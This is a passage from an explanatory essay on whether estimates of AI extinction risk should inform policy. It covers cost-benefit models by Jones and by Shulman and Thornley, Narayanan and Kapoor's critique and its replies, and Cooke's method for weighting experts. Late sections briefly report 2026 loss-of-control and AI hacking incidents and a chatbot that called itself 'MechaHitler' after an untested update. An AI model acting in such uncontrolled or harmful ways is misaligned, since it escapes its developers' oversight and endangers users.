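The example also treats the deaths as immediate. If they were 30 years away, an agency that discounts future benefits by 3% a year would value preventing them at about 41% as much, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.15% to 0.36%, just below the superforecasters' estimate. The AI Impacts figure has no date and includes outcomes in which people lose power but stay alive. On the other hand, the example leaves out people outside the United States, who would also be saved by a programme that prevents extinction.

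The $3.4 quadrillion is over a hundred times what the country produces in a year, so Americans could never pay it. It makes sense only when multiplied by a small change in risk. The EPA says its regulations typically lower people's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 per year, the same as the reduction in the table's first row. For much larger reductions, people would run out of money, so $10 million per life would overstate what they would pay.

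### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a fuller version of this calculation. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

Jones cites the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10% as evidence that experts take the danger seriously, but his model uses a risk of 1% over the next ten years. The gap is smaller than it looks because the survey's main question has no time limit, and a 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade.

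In the model, people choose how much income to give up for ten years to lower a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Further spending removes less and less. He ignores future generations and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.

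| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

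These shares look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He puts average consumption at $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person. That would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but weighs the benefit against only one year of lost consumption.

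If all ten years count as a cost, the same formula gives an optimal spending level of zero at a 1% risk, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Justifying 15.8% of GDP would take a risk of 10% within ten years, about what Evan Hubinger estimated in September 2026. The choice of expert would then matter far more than the simulations suggest.

Jones still concludes in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. This could be true if safety is cheaper to buy than he assumes. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, whereas the $100 billion programme in the earlier example removes 2% of it for about a three-hundredth as much. Neither assumption comes from data, and the shares of risk they imply the first $100 billion would remove differ by a factor of about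 17.

### Shulman and Thornley on government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid part of this problem by asking only whether one package of measures would be worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they take their risk figures mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%, the chance of one from engineered pandemics at 3%, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these figures give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

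The chapter also mentions the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but only as one of several estimates that make Ord's look reasonable. The calculation doesn't use it, and a footnote warns that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

The package would cost up to $400 billion over ten years, and Shulman and Thornley assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate its value in four steps:

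1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

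The benefits are more than 20 times the cost under the preferred assumptions of a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

The calculation depends most on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. In the cautious version, the package would break even at about one in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. The four steps don't use the estimate of total risk, but it affects how believable the 0.1-point reduction is. The package would have to remove about 5% of the total risk if that risk is 1.85%, and more than half if it is a tenth of that.

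Only a small part of the result concerns AI, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the rest is for pandemic measures, including $122 billion for a network that would monitor water and wastewater for new pathogens. The case for these measures doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, they would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion.

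The $10 billion for AI easily passes the cost-benefit test on its own. By the same cautious method, it would have to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points. Even if we use the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and spread it evenly over that period, this is 3% of the decade's risk. This is a strong case for funding safety research, but it doesn't show that a measure costing a hundred times as much would be worth it.

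### The benefits of AI that safety measures delay

The largest cost of some policies, such as delaying advanced AI, is the loss of the good that AI would have done, which a budget for safety research doesn't include. About three million Americans die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 300,000 more deaths, a loss valued at $3 trillion. To make up for that, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. That is less than 2% of the risk for someone who puts it at 5%, but almost a quarter for someone who puts it at 0.38%.

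Jones studied the same trade-off in an earlier paper on how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of that paper for non-economists, shows that the case for accepting high risks becomes weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

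The same estimate of risk can support spending on safety research without supporting a pause in AI development. A politician who cites a cost-benefit result for safety spending to argue for another measure should check whether that measure would also delay medicines.

### Measures that make things worse

A programme may also raise the risk. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, partly to gain some influence over its approach to safety. People still disagree about whether that made the world safer or helped start a race. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their deployment, and strict rules in one country can let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might even be safer, because a society would spend less time advanced enough to destroy itself but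 too poor to pay for protection.

The 2% in the worked example should therefore be an average over good and bad results. A programme with a 60% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 2.5% to it removes 2% on average. If the two chances were 30% and 70%, the programme would slightly increase the risk on average.

When a programme does harm on average, the damage grows in proportion to the risk, so someone who puts extinction at 20% has more reason to oppose the programme than someone who puts it at 1%.

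### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

Some people distrust the whole method because a large enough loss can make any probability seem important. This is a serious problem for calculations that count everyone who might live in the future. Suppose that a quadrillion people could live if humanity survives. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save a million lives on average, worth $10 trillion at $10 million per life. Nobody can tell a reduction of one in a billion from no reduction, or from a small increase, so any project with a plausible argument could justify funding this way.

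Shulman and Thornley take this objection seriously, although they are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters greatly. They argue that a government that gave full weight to future generations would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, perhaps by cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges, and that voters would not accept this. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were alive in 2025.

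Counting only living people limits how much a reduction in risk can be worth. In the worked example, lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million to the whole United States, or about a cent per person. An agency might spend that much on a study, but not on a national programme. Lowering the risk by one in a thousand would be worth $3.4 trillion, but a funder who claims a reduction that large should be able to explain how the money would achieve it.

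## Whether these probabilities should inform policy

Every calculation in the last section needs an estimate of the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use such estimates. They object to a state relying on the numbers to restrict what people may do, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

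### The argument

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past frequencies, a model of causes or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for forecasts of extinction by AI.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. Car insurers have one, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no reference class fits exactly.

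Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by modelling its causes. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. AI risk also depends on how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave, and nobody has a comparable theory of that.

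The only remaining basis for these estimates is judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

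People often trust a forecaster who has been right before, even without an explanation. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think skill at predicting elections carries over to an event as different as human extinction, and nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction.

The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from publishing a model has to explain why, and citing a forecaster's 3% estimate isn't enough unless the forecaster can explain it. Even a correct estimate would be insufficient if nobody could give the reasons for it.

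### Can a track record reveal inflated estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer risk. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

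The conclusion is too strong, because the figures assume the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the random variation cancels out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand are enough. If a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, probably none of them will happen. There would be only a 5% chance of that if the 1% forecasts were right.

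A tournament organiser could test whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks in general, for example with questions about unusual accidents or sudden changes of government. Ordinary tournaments include far too few such questions for this. Even a good result wouldn't show that the same people can judge AI, so the reference-class objection would remain.

### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors make the estimates too high. They point to self-selection into AI research and to AI safety circles, where a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They add that forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement. This overlap explains little about the tournament's superforecasters, who had few ties to the movement and gave low estimates.

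They also argue that scoring rules inflate the estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to stay towards the high end of one's range. They explain in a footnote that the best strategy is to report the mean of the range, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should say about 1%. But a cost-benefit calculation also needs the mean, so the answer isn't inflated for that purpose.

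Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they describe how officials use the numbers. In their account, experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. If officials only want to signal that experts are worried, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather they use the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which the two disagree with but which contains no number.

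Some respondents may not have had a number in mind before they were surveyed. One contributor to the discussion in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have a probability of catastrophe in mind. They may have set the idea aside for lack of evidence, but they would still give a number in a survey.

### Wrong by a factor of a thousand

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal makes a case that doesn't depend on political philosophy. The data on terrorism are unusually good. Researchers recorded the deaths in over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the numbers follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives about a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes human extinction within 50 years.

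titotal advises readers not to take that figure seriously. The data cover attacks of up to thousands of deaths, and the curve has to continue for another seven powers of ten. If it bends slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower. Its slope also changed a lot over the 50 years. If 13,000 observations can't fix the risk to within a factor of a thousand, a forecaster with no observations at all is unlikely to do better.

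Some of titotal's other reasons explain why estimates would be too high or too low. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 99% confidence that it won't erupt sounds arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can instead make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by giving him a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles. Trump won the nomination, probably in part because a candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next.

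titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that the risk is small enough to ignore. Suppose someone considers 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% equally plausible. The mean is 2.2%, nearly all of it from the highest value. A sceptic can object that 10% doesn't deserve a fifth of the weight, but then the argument is about the weights, and no data settle those either.

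### Replies

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus and used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, defends the numbers as a clearer way to communicate than words. When 23 NATO officers put figures on phrases such as "probable" and "little chance", their answers varied widely. In January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", which didn't convey a clear probability. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 45% that day and 70% two weeks later, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a vague word when they call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", because a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

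Stating estimates as numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, and one of Hickman's own examples contains one. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Readers could not have found this error if the sceptic had said only "negligible" and "more worried".

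This is a good argument for stating numbers in a debate but a weaker one for acting on them. The Ukraine forecast resolved within weeks, so the people who made it were accountable in a way that forecasters of extinction aren't. Hickman answers that we can watch who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress. But in the tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

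Aryeh Englander, who studies how to model AI risk, objects that deep uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and they give no probability or track record for it. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can know which policies raise it. Englander also asks why a good policy should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

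Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim about increased risk and argue only that nobody has justified the restrictions. That position is easier to defend but leaves open whether the restrictions would help.

In Englander's method, an official first works out the probability at which the choice would change, then asks whether the plausible estimates fall on both sides of it. The break-even probabilities in the last section are thresholds of this kind. If the same policy is best at any probability from 10% to 90%, and all the estimates lie in that range, the official doesn't need a better estimate. Even estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore be good enough for some decisions. But if titotal is right that even one in 30 million is a possible answer, the plausible estimates fall on both sides of almost every threshold.

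Other critics say that policymakers who refuse to estimate the risk still rely on an implicit estimate. For example, a government that rejects a $1 billion programme because the risk is unknowable acts as if the risk were too small to justify spending $1 billion.

This works against someone who accepts cost-benefit analysis but leaves the risk out of it. It works less well against the legitimacy argument. A jury may acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty because the evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof. But societies set that standard by weighing wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, and they might well choose a lower one if a wrongful acquittal could kill everyone.

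### Where the two sides really disagree

The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their tone suggests. Hickman doesn't claim that AI extinction has a good reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can in principle be given probabilities. They still disagree about whether an untested judgement by informed people deserves any weight. One reader of the essay asked them to imagine that a large share of national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in 2025 at about 5%. Few officials would ignore that estimate because it lacked a reference class. The comparison is imperfect, since everyone agrees that nuclear weapons exist and work.

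The burden of proof matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and for that reason they decline to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Drug law places it on the manufacturer, who must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. A drug company can do this with a trial, but an AI company can't run a trial to show that its future systems won't kill everyone. When neither side can get the proof, companies are free to build what they like if the burden falls on the state, but are barred from building at all if it falls on them.

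Narayanan and Kapoor think of the government as owing an explanation to a developer it forbids to publish a model. People who never agreed to run the risk could also ask for reasons, and "we had no reliable estimate" might not satisfy them, since reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe as easily as the belief that it is dangerous.

Legal scholars have a rule called "maximin" for catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. An article in Lawfare describes the rule and points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without fully quantifying the risks. But the rule applies only to a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and deciding whether a risk is nontrivial requires a rough probability. Restrictions also have terrible worst cases, such as a less careful country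 building the technology first.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting a lower and an upper bound on a probability instead of a single number. If three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, if none of the hidden sides has a star, and at most four in six, if they all do. The lower bound is called belief and the upper one plausibility. An official could compare both with the probability at which a measure breaks even. The measure is worth taking if that probability is below the lower bound, and not worth taking if it is above the upper one. If it falls between them, the decision has to depend on where the burden of proof lies. The gap would be very wide for extinction by AI, but it would at least accurately describe what people know.

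Even an accurate probability could mislead, because the forecaster may have already assumed a response to the risk. She might give 1% because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. If an official then cites the 1% as a reason not to regulate, the forecast no longer applies. Forecasters can avoid this problem with asteroids by estimating the chance of a collision before considering deflection. AI risk has no such natural baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

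### Two measures compared

Both sides can support requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These checks would make it harder to build a dangerous virus, with or without AI, so they have value even if the risk of extinction by AI is zero. They do burden sellers and honest researchers because of harm that somebody else might do, so the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raise still applies. But the burden is small, and an official can explain the reason for it in a sentence.

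People disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Small companies and academics would certainly lose tools they now use freely, while the benefit depends on how dangerous the models are and whether a ban would keep them from people who would misuse them.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their objections in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's risks are not those of a normal technology. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification must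 be. A ban on open models would have at least the first two.

Much of their case is practical and doesn't depend on any probability of extinction. Nuclear non-proliferation could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals catch up within months. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might oppose a ban that would delay dangerous models by only a few months, while someone who puts it at 1% might support a ban that could keep them out of circulation for decades. The two camps could therefore make more progress by studying how long a ban would hold than by arguing over the probability of extinction.

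A supporter of restrictions could also try to meet the demand for reasons. An official could point to tests in which a particular model helped people do something dangerous, rather than citing a survey. Citizens could then examine and dispute the tests.

### How the positions have changed

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they put no probabilities on their own predictions. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they recommend that governments work to reduce uncertainty, build resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm), and avoid drastic measures that would backfire if AI turns out to be normal.

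They also expected safety rules and caution to slow the use of AI in high-stakes work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that the chatbot on Elon Musk's X had called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The example doesn't refute the prediction, because running a social media chatbot isn't high-stakes work like medicine, but it did show how careless a large developer could be.

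Later that year the two camps wrote a joint piece, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025). They agreed on much about the near future and on many policy priorities, despite opposite views of the long run. LawAI, a legal research group, also supports policies that make sense across many futures. It argues for keeping the government's options open because nobody knows what transformative AI will be like. LawAI still assumes a "real possibility" of such AI within ten years, so its argument depends on at least a vague probability.

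The hacking incidents of summer 2026 changed Kapoor and Narayanan's views more than any survey had. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The AI Futures Project had been right to doubt the companies' caution. But Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm.

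They now want the law to hold AI companies liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies are run as a key way to "pace the frontier". They call for urgent action on AI hacking although they "cannot yet be certain" that attackers will gain the advantage. This is precaution, but it responds to observed incidents and a specific danger, so it meets their demand for reasons better than a p(doom) would. They haven't withdrawn the 2024 argument, and their September 2026 index, *At a glance*, still lists it among their foundational essays. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) noted that they didn't respond directly to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

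Another sceptic, Benthall (2026), objects to the vague wording of the September warnings in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, which treats risk as the product of a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability. Samuel Marks of Anthropic had warned of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and Benthall asks which outcomes could be as bad as extinction. Benthall also argues that "AI" is far too imprecise to count as a hazard. A government can defend a power station against a known type of cyberattack, but not against "AI".

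In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Alexander uses the survey only to show that people outside the companies are worried too, which it can do even if every estimate in it is wrong. This is a narrower use than the one Narayanan and Kapoor objected to when they had earlier written that policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind.

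Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, uses trends in AI to argue that the danger is real. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligent machines. Alexander replies that each generation of GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a convincing reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Officials can check much of that reasoning themselves, which they can't do with a bare estimate of 10%.

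## Standards for expert judgement, and how to check a claim

Officials who deal with nuclear reactors, volcanoes and contaminated food also need probabilities for events that are rare or have never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned its experts and opened the process to scientific review. The experts disagreed a great deal, so somebody had to decide whose answers to trust. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes testing the experts first as one way to decide.

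The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed this method, known as the classical model, in 1988. More than 100 expert panels have used it.

### Test questions with known answers

In the classical model, experts answer target questions, which a decision depends on, and test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or will learn them during the study, but the experts don't. In one US study of food poisoning, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). General knowledge questions don't work as test questions, because experts are no better at them than other people, and experts' scores on them don't predict how well they will judge matters in their own field.

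For each question, an expert usually gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form a 90% range. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain the truth.

Suppose an expert gives ten 90% ranges and only four contain the truth. If each range had an independent 90% chance of containing the truth, the probability of exactly four successes would be 210 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.00014, where 210 is the number of ways to choose four questions out of ten. Adding the chances of three, two, one and no successes gives 0.00015, so a well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse about 1.5 times in 10,000.

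| Ranges that contain the truth | Chance that a well-calibrated expert does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 26% |
| 7 of 10 | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 1.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.16% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.015% |

Seven out of ten could easily be bad luck, but four out of ten almost certainly means that the expert's ranges are too narrow.

Cooke's score is based on all three numbers an expert gives for each question, which divide the scale into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For each bin, the analyst calculates *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the share of true values that fell into the bin and *p* is the share that should have. The analyst then adds up the four results and multiplies the sum by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. A standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) gives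 the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least that far off. That probability is the score, so higher is better.

| True values in the four bins, from lowest to highest | Ranges that contain the truth | Cooke's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 0, 2, 2, 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.00003 |

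The second expert in the table would pass the simplified test perfectly but does badly on Cooke's score, because all ten true values were above the expert's medians. An expert who always slightly underestimates AI progress would have the same problem.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. If the question is what share of a population has been exposed to a hazard, a range of 5% to 10% is more useful than one of 3% to 90%. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, and calibration scores by factors of thousands or more, so an expert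 can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

Most experts do poorly on this calibration test. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 with 320 experts, and 233 of the experts scored below 0.05. If everyone had been well calibrated, only about 16 would have. Reputation doesn't help much in identifying the experts who perform well. In six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of each other correlated with experience and publications but not with performance on the questions. A senator who quotes the most famous AI researcher may be relying on the same poor indicator of accuracy.

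### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

Researchers used the classical model to estimate the damage from invasive species in the US Great Lakes. Ships had brought the species in after the St Lawrence Seaway connected the lakes to the Atlantic. The savings on transport were easy to calculate, but nobody could observe how much the fisheries would have been worth without the seaway.

Nine experts answered 41 target questions and 13 test questions on subjects such as the weight of fish landed in 2006. Government agencies published the true values after the interviews. The expert with the narrowest ranges had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion. Seven of the nine experts got no weight in the combined estimate, and the other two got 65% and 35%.

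The weighted panel put the median loss at $138 million a year, most of it from sport fishing. The researchers left wildlife watching out of the total because the experts were too uncertain about it. They calculated that closing the seaway to ocean-going ships would take 49 years to pay off, and that milder measures, such as making ships exchange their ballast water at sea, would pay off sooner. These estimates help officials choose between measures, which makes them much more useful than a statement that experts are worried about invasive species. Scientists also relied on the method to advise on the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, which began in 1995.

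The Great Lakes result rests on two of the nine experts, which is a little uncomfortable. Giving all nine equal weight produced similar medians, but the 90% ranges were 34% wider on average. In 13 of the 33 later studies, a single expert got all the weight.

### Does weighting by score work?

The weighted Great Lakes panel had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted one. But the researchers used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to grade the result, which tends to favour the weighted panel. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same criticism of the early evidence, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies.

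Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the advantage of Cooke's weights would hold on new questions. True answers to target questions are rarely available, so Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

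Cooke objects that the procedure is biased against his method. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the panel has to answer it. The objection is fair, but this sensitivity to a single question is also a weakness of the method. Cooke (2008) acknowledged that removing one of ten questions often changes the weighted panel's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

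*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) instead used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to grade them, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis and found that they did better in 42 of 49 studies, far more than chance would be likely to produce.

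The weighted panels won on the combined score because their ranges were much narrower. On calibration alone, they did slightly worse than equal weights on the held-out questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Someone who mainly wants to avoid unpleasant surprises could sensibly prefer equal weights.

Asking experts for ranges helps even if nobody uses the scores. On the salmonella question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but when the analysts combined the experts' full distributions, the median was close to the true value of 200. Over 570 predictions, averaging the medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights, so most of the improvement came from using the full distributions. Cooke and colleagues describe the 1.65 ratio as a 65% reduction in error, but going from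 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction.

Critics also doubt that a short test can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration, whereas most studies use about ten questions. Cooke and colleagues reply that if experts differed only by luck, shuffling answers among panel members should not matter, but they found that it matters a great deal. Both can be right, since ten questions may be enough to identify a very poor expert but too few to rank two reasonably good ones.

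Cooke and his co-authors produced much of the favourable evidence, though their data are public. The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular way of weighting them.

### Rules for food safety and climate reports

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, sets rules for the whole process but leaves the choice of method open. Under its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), one group establishes that the existing evidence is insufficient, another writes the questions and selects the experts, and specialists in elicitation run the sessions. The specialists can lead a discussion to reach an agreed estimate, use Cooke's method, or run a written Delphi study. The experts receive training in probability beforehand.

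EFSA expects a published report of the results, a technical document that lets the public review every step, and a confidential summary for each expert of their contribution. To save effort, it has the team make rough estimates of every quantity, work out which ones affect the conclusion most, and use the full procedure only for those.

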